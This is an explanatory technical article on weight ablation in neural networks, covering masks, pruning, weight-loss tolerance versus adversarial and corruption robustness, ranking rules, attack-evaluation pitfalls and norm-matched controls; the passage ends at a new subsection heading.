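# Weight ablation: testing which parameters a neural network relies on for robustness

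## What weight ablation is and which kinds of robustness it tests

Weight ablation is a method for studying a trained neural network by damaging it. A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Each weight sets the strength of one connection, and training finds its value. In an ablation, the experimenter sets some weights to zero, leaves the rest unchanged, and runs the network again to see what it can no longer do.

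Researchers use weight ablation to find out how redundant a network is, whether its performance depends mostly on a few weights, and which weights a particular behaviour depends on. They often describe the results in terms of "robustness", which has two meanings here. A network can be robust in one sense and fragile in the other.

### The mask

Write the trained network as f(x; θ), where x is an input, such as an image, and θ is the full list of weights. An ablation adds a second list of the same length, the mask m, which has a 0 for every removed weight and a 1 everywhere else. The ablated network is

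f(x; θ ⊙ m)

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists position by position. The removal fraction is the share of zeros in the mask, counted over the weights that the experimenter treats as eligible for removal. (The pruning literature calls it sparsity.) Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, use the same notation with one mask per layer, to simulate chip faults that leave a weight stuck at zero.

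A very small case shows most of what can happen. Suppose a layer has three inputs and one output, with weights 2, −0.5 and 0.1, and suppose a positive output means "cat". For the input (1, 2, 30) the three connections contribute 2, −1 and 3, so the output is 4. For the input (1, 2, 0) they contribute 2, −1 and 0, so the output is 1. Both inputs count as cats until someone starts removing weights:

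| Mask | Output for (1, 2, 30) | Output for (1, 2, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 1), nothing removed | 4 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1), largest weight removed | 2 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 0), smallest weight removed | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0), both removed | −1 | −1 |

On the first input, the smallest weight matters most because it multiplies a large number. Removing either the largest or the smallest weight alone doesn't change the answer, but removing both flips it. On the second input, the smallest weight has no effect and the largest decides the answer. A real network has millions of weights and nonlinear steps between its layers, so nobody can predict these effects just by looking at the weights, and people run ablation experiments to find them.

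### How ablation differs from pruning and from removing neurons

Pruning is the same operation, but its purpose is to make a network smaller. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) wanted image classifiers that could run on mobile devices, where fetching a number from main memory took several hundred times as much energy as adding two numbers. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, they trained a network, deleted every connection whose weight fell below a threshold, and retrained what was left. This reduced AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy.

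Retraining after removing weights is useful in engineering, but it undermines an ablation experiment. The surviving weights change to make up for the missing ones, so the final accuracy measures what a sparser network can learn rather than what the original network was using. The ablation result from Han and colleagues is therefore the one they measured without retraining. In that test they could remove only about half the connections without losing accuracy, fewer than with retraining.

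Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example of removing weights as a probe in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*. They trained small networks to distinguish either an easy or a hard pair of image classes, then removed the smallest weights step by step without retraining. Accuracy fell much faster in the networks trained on the hard pair. They used the rate of decline to measure how demanding the task was, and were not trying to save memory.

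The effect of ablation also depends on whether single weights or whole neurons are removed. A neuron adds up many weighted inputs and passes on a single number, its activation, so removing it disables all of those weights at once. In the second layer of Dangarikar and Merkel's network, for instance, each filter (the equivalent of a neuron in an image network) has 288 incoming weights. Network scientists have long known that removing a node does more damage than removing one link, because it disables all of the node's links (*Statistical mechanics of complex networks*). Papers do not always use "neuron" in this sense. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) study individual weights but call them "weight-level neurons", so a reader who misses their definition could mistake the results for findings about whole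 neurons.

Much of the research on interpretability, which studies how networks compute their answers, uses "ablation" to mean an intervention on activations. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes it as setting the output of a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer to zero during a run. Zeroing a neuron's output is equivalent to weight ablation that zeroes all of the neuron's outgoing weights. The two methods differ when the experimenter replaces the neuron's activation with its average instead of zero. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recommends the average because a component may never output zero in normal operation, and forcing it to do so can itself disrupt the network. Weight ablation can cause the same kind of disruption.

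Activation patching differs even more from weight ablation. The experimenter runs the network on one input and replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, stresses that patching alters a single run, while a weight edit alters the parameters behind every run, and proves that the two can disagree in a simplified model. The three-weight layer gives an example. Patching the third connection's contribution from the input (1, 2, 30) into the run on (1, 2, 0) raises the output from 1 to 4, but ablating the third weight on that same run leaves the output at 1. The results differ because patching measures the difference between two inputs, whereas ablation measures the connection's existing contribution, which is zero here.

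### Two meanings of robustness

Weight-loss tolerance is how well a network keeps its performance on ordinary inputs when it loses weights. Input robustness is how well it keeps its performance when inputs are adversarial, corrupted, or drawn from a different distribution. An experimenter tests weight-loss tolerance by changing the weights θ while keeping the input x fixed, and input robustness by changing x while keeping θ fixed.

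Two networks can be equally robust to input changes but differ in how well they tolerate losing weights. Suppose one network computes 2x with a single weight of 2, and another computes it as x + x, using two parallel paths with a weight of 1 on each. They give the same output for every input, so their input robustness is identical. If one weight in each is set to zero, the single-path network outputs 0, while the two-path network still outputs x, which at least has the right sign. *Synaptic balancing* (2021) makes the point for recurrent networks (networks that feed their activity back into themselves) that the sensitivity of outputs to inputs depends only on the function the network computes. Tolerance to weight loss also depends on how the weights are arranged to compute that function.

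Input robustness itself covers several things:

- **Adversarial examples** are inputs that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that the network gets them wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the alterations as small but "intentionally worst-case". In the illustration that *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses, a network recognises a picture of a panda and then misnames a second picture that looks identical to a human.
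- **Common corruptions** are the ordinary ways in which images go bad, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built, has 15 types at five levels of severity.
- **Distribution shift** means that the inputs in use differ in kind from the training data. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives the example of models that have mostly seen everyday photographs and then meet medical images or charts. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled a benchmark of such shifts from real settings.

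Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the average E_c[P(f(c(x)) = y)], where y is the correct label and corruptions c are weighted by roughly how often they occur in the world. They define adversarial robustness as the minimum of P(f(x + δ) = y) over all perturbations δ smaller than some budget b. A model can improve on one measure without improving on the other. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) notes that features which tiny adversarial changes can destroy may still withstand other shifts, so it tests adversarial robustness and robustness to other shifts separately. Hendrycks and Dietterich add that many authors write "robustness" when they mean only the adversarial kind.

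Recent models still have these robustness problems. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six industry-scale vision models against everyday edits such as brightness changes and JPEG compression and found them generally non-robust. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) warns that high scores on curated tests do not guarantee that vision-language models will be reliable when their inputs shift in real use.

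For a trained network with one kind of robustness and much less of the other, Dangarikar and Merkel's experiment is the most direct. They trained a three-layer image network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and then gave it adversarial training: five more passes through the data with attacked images mixed in. Their strongest attack, projected gradient descent, nudges every pixel 40 times in the direction that raises the network's error, while keeping the total change to any pixel within 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also zeroed random weights. Crossing the two treatments gives four accuracies, each a mean over five training runs with its standard deviation:

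| | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All weights present | 98.4% ± 0.2 | 91.2% ± 0.9 |
| 40% of weights zeroed | 70.4% ± 31.1 | 60.5% ± 29.5 |

The top row shows high input robustness, and the left column shows poor tolerance to weight loss. The adversarially trained networks withstand a strong attack on their inputs, but removing weights lowers their accuracy on ordinary digits by 28 points on average. Networks without adversarial training began to degrade only at higher removal fractions, with the two curves separating after about 20%. Results varied widely, however, with a standard deviation of 31 points over five runs, so some networks barely degraded while others collapsed. Dangarikar and Merkel claim only the direction of the effect, not its precise size.

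Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, that small fully connected networks trained adversarially were at least as vulnerable to changes in their weights as standard models. They shifted the weights slightly in the most damaging direction rather than zeroing them, so their result supports the general pattern but does not replicate the ablation.

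The bottom right cell of the table combines both kinds of damage and is easy to misread. Removing the weights lowered accuracy under attack by about 31 points, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 28, so most of the loss has nothing to do with attacks. Measuring whether removing weights makes a network more or less robust to altered inputs requires separating the effect of the attack from the general loss of accuracy.

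Conversely, a network can work without many of its weights but still perform poorly on corrupted images. *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (2024) found that the amount of pruning had little effect on how well image classifiers handled corrupted images, but that accuracy fell from over 90% on clean images to under 55% on the most severely corrupted ones. This evidence is less direct than an ablation alone would give, because pruning often includes retraining.

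### Causal reliance, and why a large weight is not proof of it

A behaviour causally relies on a set of weights if intervening on those weights, with the rest held fixed, changes the behaviour. Testing this requires running the network with the weights changed, whereas a weight's magnitude (its absolute value) can be read directly from θ. Magnitude may be a good or bad guide to reliance, and only intervening on the weights can show which.

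To test whether a weight's magnitude indicates its importance, Chen and colleagues zeroed weights one at a time in image classifiers, recorded how much accuracy changed, and compared that ranking with the ranking by magnitude. The top tenths of the two rankings shared at most about a quarter of their weights. Unrelated rankings would share about a tenth, so magnitude carries some information, but it misses most of the weights whose individual removal has the largest effect on accuracy.

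In the three-weight layer, the answer "cat" relies on the largest weight for one input but not for the other. For the input (1, 2, 30), it relies on the largest and smallest weights as a pair, but on neither alone. A claim of reliance therefore has to specify the behaviour, the inputs and the set of weights. Even then, an ablation supports only a limited causal conclusion.

### Where the method came from

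The interventional definition is older than most of the networks to which people now apply it. In 1990 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined the "saliency" of a parameter as the change in the training objective (the error that training tries to reduce) that results from deleting it. Deleting meant setting it to zero and freezing it there. Testing every parameter this way was too laborious at the time, so they estimated the effect. They assumed that training had reached a minimum of the error, that the error surface was close to quadratic around it, and that the effects of separate deletions simply add up. Under those assumptions, deleting a parameter u_k raises the error by

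s_k = h_kk u_k² / 2

where h_kk is the second derivative of the error with respect to that parameter, in other words how sharply the error curves as the parameter changes. Magnitude enters the formula, but so does curvature. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 1,000 has a saliency of 5, and a weight of 1 with a curvature of 2 has a saliency of 1.

Le Cun and colleagues tested their saliency estimates on a digit recogniser with 2,578 free parameters. Deleting parameters in order of saliency, lowest first, raised the error far less than deleting the smallest weights first. Random deletion raised it so much that the curve did not fit on the same graph. The predicted error stayed close to the true error for roughly the first 800 deletions, then diverged, partly because the combined effect of the deletions was no longer the sum of their separate effects. The main aim was a smaller network, but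 Le Cun and colleagues also used the saliencies to inspect an earlier design and were surprised to find that they could remove an entire layer. The later paper *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon, states more bluntly that deleting the smallest weights often removes the wrong ones.

Researchers returned to magnitude anyway, because it takes almost no computation. In 2015, Han and colleagues used it on networks tens of thousands of times larger than that digit recogniser, setting a threshold for each layer and retraining to repair the damage. Their success made removing the smallest weights first a standard pruning rule, but because the method includes retraining, it provides little evidence about which weights the original network needed.

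The contrast between random and targeted removal has a separate origin in the study of networks such as the internet. In 2000, Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared random failures with deliberate attacks on the most connected nodes in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*. In networks where a few hubs hold most of the links, removing the 5% of nodes with the most links doubled the average shortest path between two nodes, while removing 5% at random left it unchanged. In networks where all nodes have about the same number of links, random and targeted removal had about the same effect.

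The same comparison can be made in neural networks by removing weights either at random or largest first, to test whether importance is spread out or concentrated. Some language models contain a "super weight", a single weight whose removal destroys their ability to produce text. The analogy is imperfect because Albert and colleagues removed nodes, whereas weight ablation removes links. They also measured whether paths survived, which is a much weaker requirement than computing the right answer.

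## How to run a weight ablation: what to remove, how much, and what to measure

A weight ablation starts from a finished network. The experimenter saves a copy of the trained weights, switches off all training, and puts the network in evaluation mode, so that the same input always gives the same output. The rest is a loop: copy the saved weights, zero some of them, measure, and discard the damaged copy. For an image classifier it looks like this:

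```
θ0 = saved trained weights          # never edited
E  = positions of eligible weights

for each rule (random, smallest-first, largest-first):
    for each draw:                  # one draw is enough for the magnitude rules
        order = E, shuffled or sorted by |θ0|
        for each removal fraction p:
            θ = copy of θ0
            set θ to 0 at the first p·|E| positions of order
            attack the test images, using θ
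            record for every image: correct unaltered? correct attacked?

repeat everything for each independently trained network
```

This version ranks all eligible weights together. To rank within layers instead, the experimenter sorts each layer separately and removes the fraction p from each. The experimenter copies θ0 afresh for each run because zeros left over from a random run would make the largest-first run measure both kinds of damage.

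### Which weights are eligible

Networks also contain parameters that are not connection strengths. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs, and normalisation parameters rescale and shift a whole channel of activations. Chen and colleagues leave biases out of their ranking because bias magnitudes follow a different scale and would distort the order. Zeroing one normalisation scale would shut off the channel, which amounts to removing a neuron.

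*Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) also excludes both kinds when pruning a small intrusion detector, a network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types. Removing 80% of the detector's eligible weights removes 78.4% of all its parameters. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) leaves unpruned the first layer, which turns text into vectors, and the last, which scores possible next words. The remaining layers hold about 99% of the parameters.

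Batch normalisation, common in image networks, needs separate handling. It subtracts a stored mean from each channel and divides by a stored standard deviation, both computed during training. After an ablation the activations usually vary less, but the layer still divides by the larger standard deviation from training, so its output varies less too. *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) shows how this reduction compounds across layers. If each of 25 layers keeps 90% of the variance it receives, the last layer has 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, of the original variance. Its activations are then almost the same for every input, so the network can't tell inputs apart.

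The image classifier ResNet-152 scored under 1% on ImageNet after the smallest 80% of its weights were removed. Saikumar and Varghese raised that to 68.2% without changing any trainable weight, so most of the apparent damage came from the collapsed signal rather than the loss of indispensable weights. The same kind of repair, recomputing the stored statistics, did not help Biswas's detector immediately after pruning. Its macro-F1, a score that gives every class equal weight, went from 0.008 to 0.006, compared with 0.542 for the intact network. The repair did help after the pruned detector was trained further. Strictly, an ablation holds everything else fixed, including the stored statistics, so recomputing them is an extra intervention, and it is worth reporting results with and without it.

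### Ranking across the whole network or within each layer

In smallest-first removal, global ranking uses one magnitude threshold for the whole network, while layerwise ranking gives each layer its own, so that every layer loses the same share. The total number of zeros is the same, but they fall in very different places. Biswas removed 80% of the detector's weights under each rule and counted what was left, averaging over five trained networks:

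| Layer | Weights | Left after layerwise ranking | Left after global ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First convolution | 192 | 38 (20%) | 136 (71%) |
| Second convolution | 24,576 | 4,915 (20%) | 2,598 (11%) |
| Output layer | 4,352 | 870 (20%) | 3,090 (71%) |

Macro-F1 ended at 0.271 with layerwise ranking and 0.527 with global ranking. Biswas trained the networks for eight more passes after removing the weights, so these scores do not measure pure ablation, but the difference comes from where the weights were removed. The first layer has 64 filters with three incoming weights each. If each weight is removed with probability s, a filter loses all three with probability s³, which is 0.51 at s = 0.8. About half the filters therefore receive no input, so weight ablation in that layer amounts to neuron ablation. When Biswas kept those 192 weights and pruned the other layers as before,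 macro-F1 was 0.529.

Global ranking can fail in the opposite way. Suppose one layer has 100 weights between 0.5 and 1, and the next has 900 weights between 0.01 and 0.1. Removing the smallest 90% globally removes every weight in the second layer and none in the first. If every signal has to pass through the second layer, the output no longer depends on the input.

Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, call this layer collapse. In an untrained image network, they found that removing the smallest weights across the whole network emptied the widest layers first, because standard initialisation gives wide layers smaller weights. Random removal emptied the layer with the fewest weights first, because it takes about the same share from every layer. Larger layers can still have smaller weights after training.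 In a similar network that they trained, the average squared weight in a layer moved towards a linear relationship with the inverse of the layer's size.

Largest-first removal has the same bias in reverse. The weights that survive global removal of the smallest 80% are the largest 20%, so removing the largest 20% globally from Biswas's detector would delete 71% of the first layer, 71% of the output layer and only 11% of the layer between them. If accuracy then collapsed, either the size of the weights or their location might be responsible. The experimenter would need a control with the same number of removals in each layer to tell which.

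One compromise is to rank weights globally by a score that takes the layer into account. *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* (2020) divides each squared weight by the sum of squares of all weights in its layer that are at least as large. A layer with weights 1, 2 and 3 gets the scores 1/14, 4/13 and 9/9. The largest weight in each layer scores 1, so every layer keeps at least one connection.

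Neither ranking is better in general, even for compression. In a matched comparison on language models, *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports lower perplexity for global ranking in all ten tests on the C4 text dataset and mixed results on WikiText-2. For an ablation, the choice depends on the question. Global ranking tests the largest or smallest weights in the whole network, while layerwise ranking keeps the distribution of damage across layers constant. In either case, a table of how many weights each layer lost lets the reader check whether any layer was emptied.

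### How far to sweep, and how often to repeat

Testing only one removal fraction can be misleading. Biswas varied the fraction of weights removed from the detector's first layer while holding removal in the other layers at 80%. Macro-F1 fell by 0.013 with the first layer intact, 0.014 with 20% of its weights removed, 0.055 at 50%, 0.271 at 80% and 0.468 at 90%. Testing only at 20% would have made the layer look almost entirely redundant.

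A sweep that removes the largest weights first needs much finer steps at the start, because steps of 10% are too coarse to show which of these weights matter most. Chen and colleagues divided the top tenth of weights into bands as small as the top 0.001%. In their larger networks, the damage that retraining could not repair came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%.

The fraction removed also needs a stated denominator. Removing 10% of the original weights eight times removes 80% of them, but removing 10% of the remaining weights eight times removes only 57%. The difference is even larger in networks that are already sparse. In *Deconstructing the Structure of Sparse Neural Networks*, Van Gelder, Wortsman and Ehsani (2020) ablated digit classifiers in which 90.5% of the connections were already absent. Removing half of the surviving weights in those networks would affect under 5% of the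 possible connections.

Their experiment also supports using more than one removal rule. Networks built by RigL, a method that keeps replacing the smallest weights during training, tolerated smallest-first removal better than networks with randomly chosen connections. That advantage largely disappeared under random removal, where networks built by two other methods did slightly better than both the RigL and the randomly connected networks. A claim that one network tolerates weight loss better than another should therefore name the removal rule.

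The effect of removing random weights varies with both the weights drawn and the trained network they are drawn from. Dangarikar and Merkel attribute the standard deviation of 31 points in their results to the particular pattern of zeroed weights. But each of their five runs also started training from a different initialisation, so the spread mixes the two sources. Several draws on each of several trained networks would separate them. With only five runs, the standard error of the mean is also about 14 points, so only very large effects can be compared.

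The two magnitude rules always pick the same weights in a given network (apart from ties), so measuring how much their results vary requires training more networks. Jankowski and colleagues trained from 100 initialisations and plotted the median and interquartile range. These statistics suit ablation data because when some networks collapse and others hardly change, a mean accuracy of 70% may describe none of them. Chen and colleagues averaged ten random draws for their baseline but gave no estimates of variance, and they acknowledge that they therefore can't distinguish the effect of several groups of smaller weights from noise.

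### Other ways to disturb a weight

Zeroing is the most drastic way to take a connection out, but an experimenter can also disturb it:

| Operation | New value of weight w | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeroing | 0 | −w |
| Scaling by a factor a | aw | (a − 1)w |
| Flipping the sign | −w | −2w |
| Adding a constant or random noise e | w + e | e |
| Keeping only the sign | +1 or −1 | ±1 − w |

These operations test different things. For instance, replacing every weight with its sign tests whether the network depends on the exact sizes of its weights. When Jankowski and colleagues did this, the accuracy of networks trained on the hard pair of image classes fell to chance, while networks trained on the easy pair stayed fairly accurate.

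Chen and colleagues compared scaling weights with adding to them in ResNet-18, an image classifier. Dividing the largest tenth of the weights by a fixed factor lowered accuracy by 79 points, compared with 3 points for a random tenth. Adding a fixed amount to the largest tenth instead lowered accuracy by 45 points, compared with 6 for a random tenth. They warn that scaling changes larger weights by larger amounts, so part of its effect reflects the design of the test, and they consider the additive results more directly comparable.

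As the table shows, zeroing also changes large weights more than small ones, since the change is −w. Some of the extra damage from removing large weights therefore comes from the larger change. The test can still show whether the network relies on those weights, but we can't conclude from the extra damage that large weights are more sensitive per unit of change.

### From a weight change to an activation change

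Each of these operations replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + ΔW. If x is the input to the layer, its output changes by

δ = ΔW·x

which is the starting point of the analysis by Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*. For a single output, zeroing a set of weights gives δ = −Σ w_j x_j, summed over the removed connections. A weight's effect is therefore the product of its value and its input.

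This is why, in the three-weight layer, the smallest weight mattered most on the input (1, 2, 30) and not at all on (1, 2, 0). Magnitude alone can't predict this because it doesn't depend on x.

To score weights over many inputs, take the average squared change, E‖δ‖². For one output it expands to

E[δ²] = Σ_j Σ_k w_j w_k E[x_j x_k]

where both sums run over the removed connections. Dropping the terms with j ≠ k, which describe how pairs of inputs vary together, leaves Σ w_j² E[x_j²]. Each weight now has its own score, and its square root, up to a constant, is the score that Sun and colleagues use in their method, Wanda:

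S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

Here W_ij is the weight connecting input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖₂ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over a sample of text. If the cross terms vanish and every input has the same average square, ‖X_j‖₂ doesn't affect the ranking, so the weights are ranked by their magnitude |W_ij| alone.

Taking the two inputs above as the whole sample, the scores are:

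| Weight | Its inputs | ‖X_j‖₂ | Magnitude score | Wanda score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 |
| −0.5 | 2, 2 | 2.83 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 30, 0 | 30 | 0.1 | 3.00 |

The smallest weight has the highest Wanda score. The terms that Wanda drops matter when several weights are removed together. Removing the first weight alone gives an average squared change of 4 and removing the third alone gives 4.5, but removing both gives 14.5, because their contributions have the same sign and add up. Removing the second and third together gives only 2.5, less than removing the third alone, because their contributions partly cancel. SparseGPT, another pruning method for language models, approximates the full expression, but unlike Wanda it also adjusts the surviving weights, so its results do not come from ablation alone.

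The input term makes the most difference in language models, because a few of their internal features are about 100 times larger than the rest. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights in the eligible layers of LLaMA-7B, without retraining, and averaged its accuracy over seven tasks. The intact model scored 60.0%, the model pruned by Wanda 54.2%, and the model pruned by magnitude 46.9%. In MobileNet, an image classifier, Saikumar and Varghese found that more elaborate pruning scores based on the training loss improved on magnitude by at most about 2% when the surviving weights stayed fixed. The two experiments compared magnitude with different pruning scores, but the contrast suggests that magnitude is a more reasonable proxy when inputs have similar sizes.

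The formula describes only the layer in which the weights were removed. Later layers may amplify or cancel the change, and a change of a given size may do more damage in one layer than in another. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore argues that layer-local scores such as Wanda's offer no basis for ranking weights across layers. Sun and colleagues compare only weights that feed the same output. In language models, this worked better than comparing all the weights in a layer, even when they ranked by magnitude, but they saw no such benefit in image classifiers.

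### Measuring performance on ordinary and attacked inputs

Researchers usually measure tolerance to weight loss by accuracy on held-out images or perplexity on held-out text. A single overall score can hide much of the damage. In Biswas's layerwise-pruned detector, accuracy fell from 71% to 55%, which looks moderate, but macro-F1 halved and 17 of the 34 classes suffered substantial losses. On the coarser task of telling malicious traffic from harmless traffic, the F1 score for attacks rose slightly, from 0.969 to 0.972, because the pruned detector was also flagging most of the harmless traffic.

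When testing input robustness, the experimenter can reuse one set of images with common corruptions such as blur, because these don't depend on the network. Adversarial examples need to be recomputed for each ablated network, because the attacker computes them from a particular network's gradients, which measure how its error changes with each pixel. Images computed from the intact network exploit that network's weaknesses, and the ablated network may have different ones. If the ablated network classifies those images correctly, that may only be because the attack was designed for the intact network.

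Robust accuracy is ideally the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed alteration. *RobustBlack* (2024) explains that computing this share exactly is generally intractable and that an attack gives only an upper bound. Reusing alterations crafted against the intact network makes the bound looser, so each ablation mask needs a new attack at full strength.

Even a fresh attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to the attacker because they were wrong, random, or extremely small or large. Rounding can cause this problem. With the usual training loss, the gradient at the output is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. If the network is so confident that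 the computer rounds the correct class to exactly 1 and the others to 0, the gradient is zero and the attack leaves the image unchanged, even though a small change might have flipped the answer. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) documents zero gradients in networks that read voting ballots, and an attack that overcame them with a modified loss function.

An ablation can cause or fix this problem, since removing weights changes the scale of the outputs. If the intact network is overconfident, removing some large weights could restore a usable gradient and make the network look less robust when only the attack has improved. A zero gradient can also be genuine, because if the ablation has cut every path from a pixel to the output, changing that pixel has no effect on the output.

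Some checks help tell the cases apart. An attacker who can see the weights should do better than one who can't, and giving the attack more steps should raise its success rate, according to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021). *Defensive Quantization* (2019) describes a network that failed the first check. Its activations had only a few allowed levels, and an attack without access to the network left its accuracy at 61.6%, lower than the 71.0% under an attack with access. Running several different attacks gives further protection. AutoAttack, the standard benchmark, combines attacks with and without access to the network's internals, as *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes.

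The attack can also be too strong to reveal a loss of robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a network with ordinary training classified none of 10,000 attacked images correctly. No ablation could lower that score, so the test would need a smaller attack budget or an adversarially trained network.

### Separating the effect of the attack from the general loss of accuracy

Robust accuracy tends to fall along with clean accuracy, because a network that misclassifies an unaltered image will usually misclassify the attacked version too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends always reporting clean accuracy, and in an ablation either number is hard to interpret without the other.

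Conditional robust accuracy is the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. It is one minus the attack success rate as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines it, counted only over inputs that the network got right to begin with. Suppose an ablation has these results on 1,000 images:

| | Intact network | Ablated network |
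| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct when unaltered | 900 (90%) | 600 (60%) |
| Still correct when attacked | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Conditional robust accuracy | 500/900 = 55.6% | 300/600 = 50% |

Robust accuracy has fallen by 20 points, which sounds as though the removed weights were protecting the network from attacks. Conditional robust accuracy has fallen by less than 6. Had it stayed at 55.6%, the ablated network would still have dropped to 33.3% robust accuracy simply by getting fewer images right, so the loss of clean accuracy accounts for 16.7 of the 20 points and greater vulnerability for 3.3. (Applying the two changes in the opposite order splits the loss into 15 and 5.)

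The conditional figure can also mislead, because the 600 images are not a random sample of the 900. Suppose ablation caused errors only on images that the attack could already flip, and all 500 robust images stayed robust. Conditional robust accuracy would then rise to 500/600, or 83%, even though the network had not become more robust on any image. To check for this, the experimenter can compare the two networks' robust accuracy on the images that both classify correctly.

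Dangarikar and Merkel's results show how the ratio can mislead. Dividing their mean accuracy under the stronger attack by their mean clean accuracy gives 93% for the intact networks and 86% with 40% of the weights zeroed. With 80% zeroed, the ratio is 96%, but clean accuracy is only 11.8%, barely above chance for ten digits. A network that gives nearly the same answer to every image is hard to attack because its answer hardly depends on the image.

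Under the weaker, single-step attack, the same networks score 12.8%, more than on unaltered images, so the ratio would be 108%. Unlike a true share, this ratio can exceed 100% because its numerator includes images that the networks got wrong when unaltered but right when attacked. The pseudocode records both outcomes for every image so that the experimenter can leave those images out.

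## Controls that make random, small-weight and large-weight removal comparable

Removing the largest 10%, the smallest 10% or a random 10% of a network's weights changes the network by very different amounts. If the network does worst without its largest weights, those weights may have had a special role, or removing them may just have been a bigger change. Controls are extra runs that help distinguish between such explanations. In this section, robustness means how well a network tolerates losing weights, except in a study of sycophancy where the inputs also change.

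### Equal counts remove unequal amounts

One measure of how much an ablation takes away is the squared norm of the removed weights, meaning the sum of their squares. Suppose the weights follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and write φ for its density. The average squared weight is then 1, so the share of the squared norm that lies in weights with magnitude above a threshold t is

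2 ∫ w² φ(w) dw (from t to infinity) = 2tφ(t) + p

where p is the fraction of weights above the threshold. The equality comes from integration by parts, because the slope of φ at w is −wφ(w). For the weights below a threshold, the share is q − 2tφ(t), where q is the fraction below it.

| Weights removed | Threshold t | Calculation | Share of squared norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest 10% | 1.645 | 2 × 1.645 × 0.1031 + 0.1 | 44% |
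| Random 10% | none | every weight equally likely | 10% on average |
| Smallest 10% | 0.126 | 0.1 − 2 × 0.1257 × 0.3958 | 0.05% |
| Smallest 50% | 0.674 | 0.5 − 2 × 0.6745 × 0.3178 | 7% |

If the weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the largest tenth by magnitude holds over 800 times as much squared norm as the smallest tenth. Even the smallest half holds less than a random tenth. These shares depend on the shape of the distribution but not on its standard deviation. The largest tenth holds about 27% of the squared norm in a uniform distribution centred on zero and about 60% in a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. For a real network, the experimenter can calculate the shares directly by adding up the squared weights.

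If a layer's inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, zeroing weights changes the layer's output by an average squared amount proportional to the squared norm of those weights. Removing the largest tenth of the weights then causes 4.4 times the average squared change of removing a random tenth, even if no weight has a special role. We should therefore expect largest-first removal to do the most damage and smallest-first the least because of size alone, so finding that order is weak evidence of anything else.

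### Matching the amount removed

The most direct correction is to stop each rule when it has removed the same squared norm instead of the same number of weights. For normally distributed weights, the removal fractions then come out as follows:

| Squared norm removed | Smallest-first | Random | Largest-first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 27% of weights | 1% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 56% | 10% | 1.2% |
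| 44% | 85% | 44% | 10% |

If largest-first removal still does more damage at equal norm, the total amount removed can't explain the difference. But matching the norm means removing very different numbers of weights. Removing the smallest 85% may leave whole neurons without inputs, while removing the largest 10% may not, so smallest-first removal can do more damage for a reason unrelated to the importance of small weights. No choice of weights matches both count and norm, since the smallest 10% will never contain 44% of the norm. It makes sense to report both comparisons, and to match the norm separately in each layer so that both methods remove the same amount from each one.

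The controls need to match the size of the change, which is not always the size of the weights. In *DV-Lens*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited whole columns of weights in language models to make chosen words more or less likely. Some of their edits add a new direction to a column in proportion to its norm, so two columns with equal norms change by equal amounts. Their ablation instead subtracts only the part of a column that points along a chosen direction, so two columns with the same norm can lose very different amounts. Zeroing avoids this complication because it removes the whole weight.

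### Random changes of the same size to the same weights

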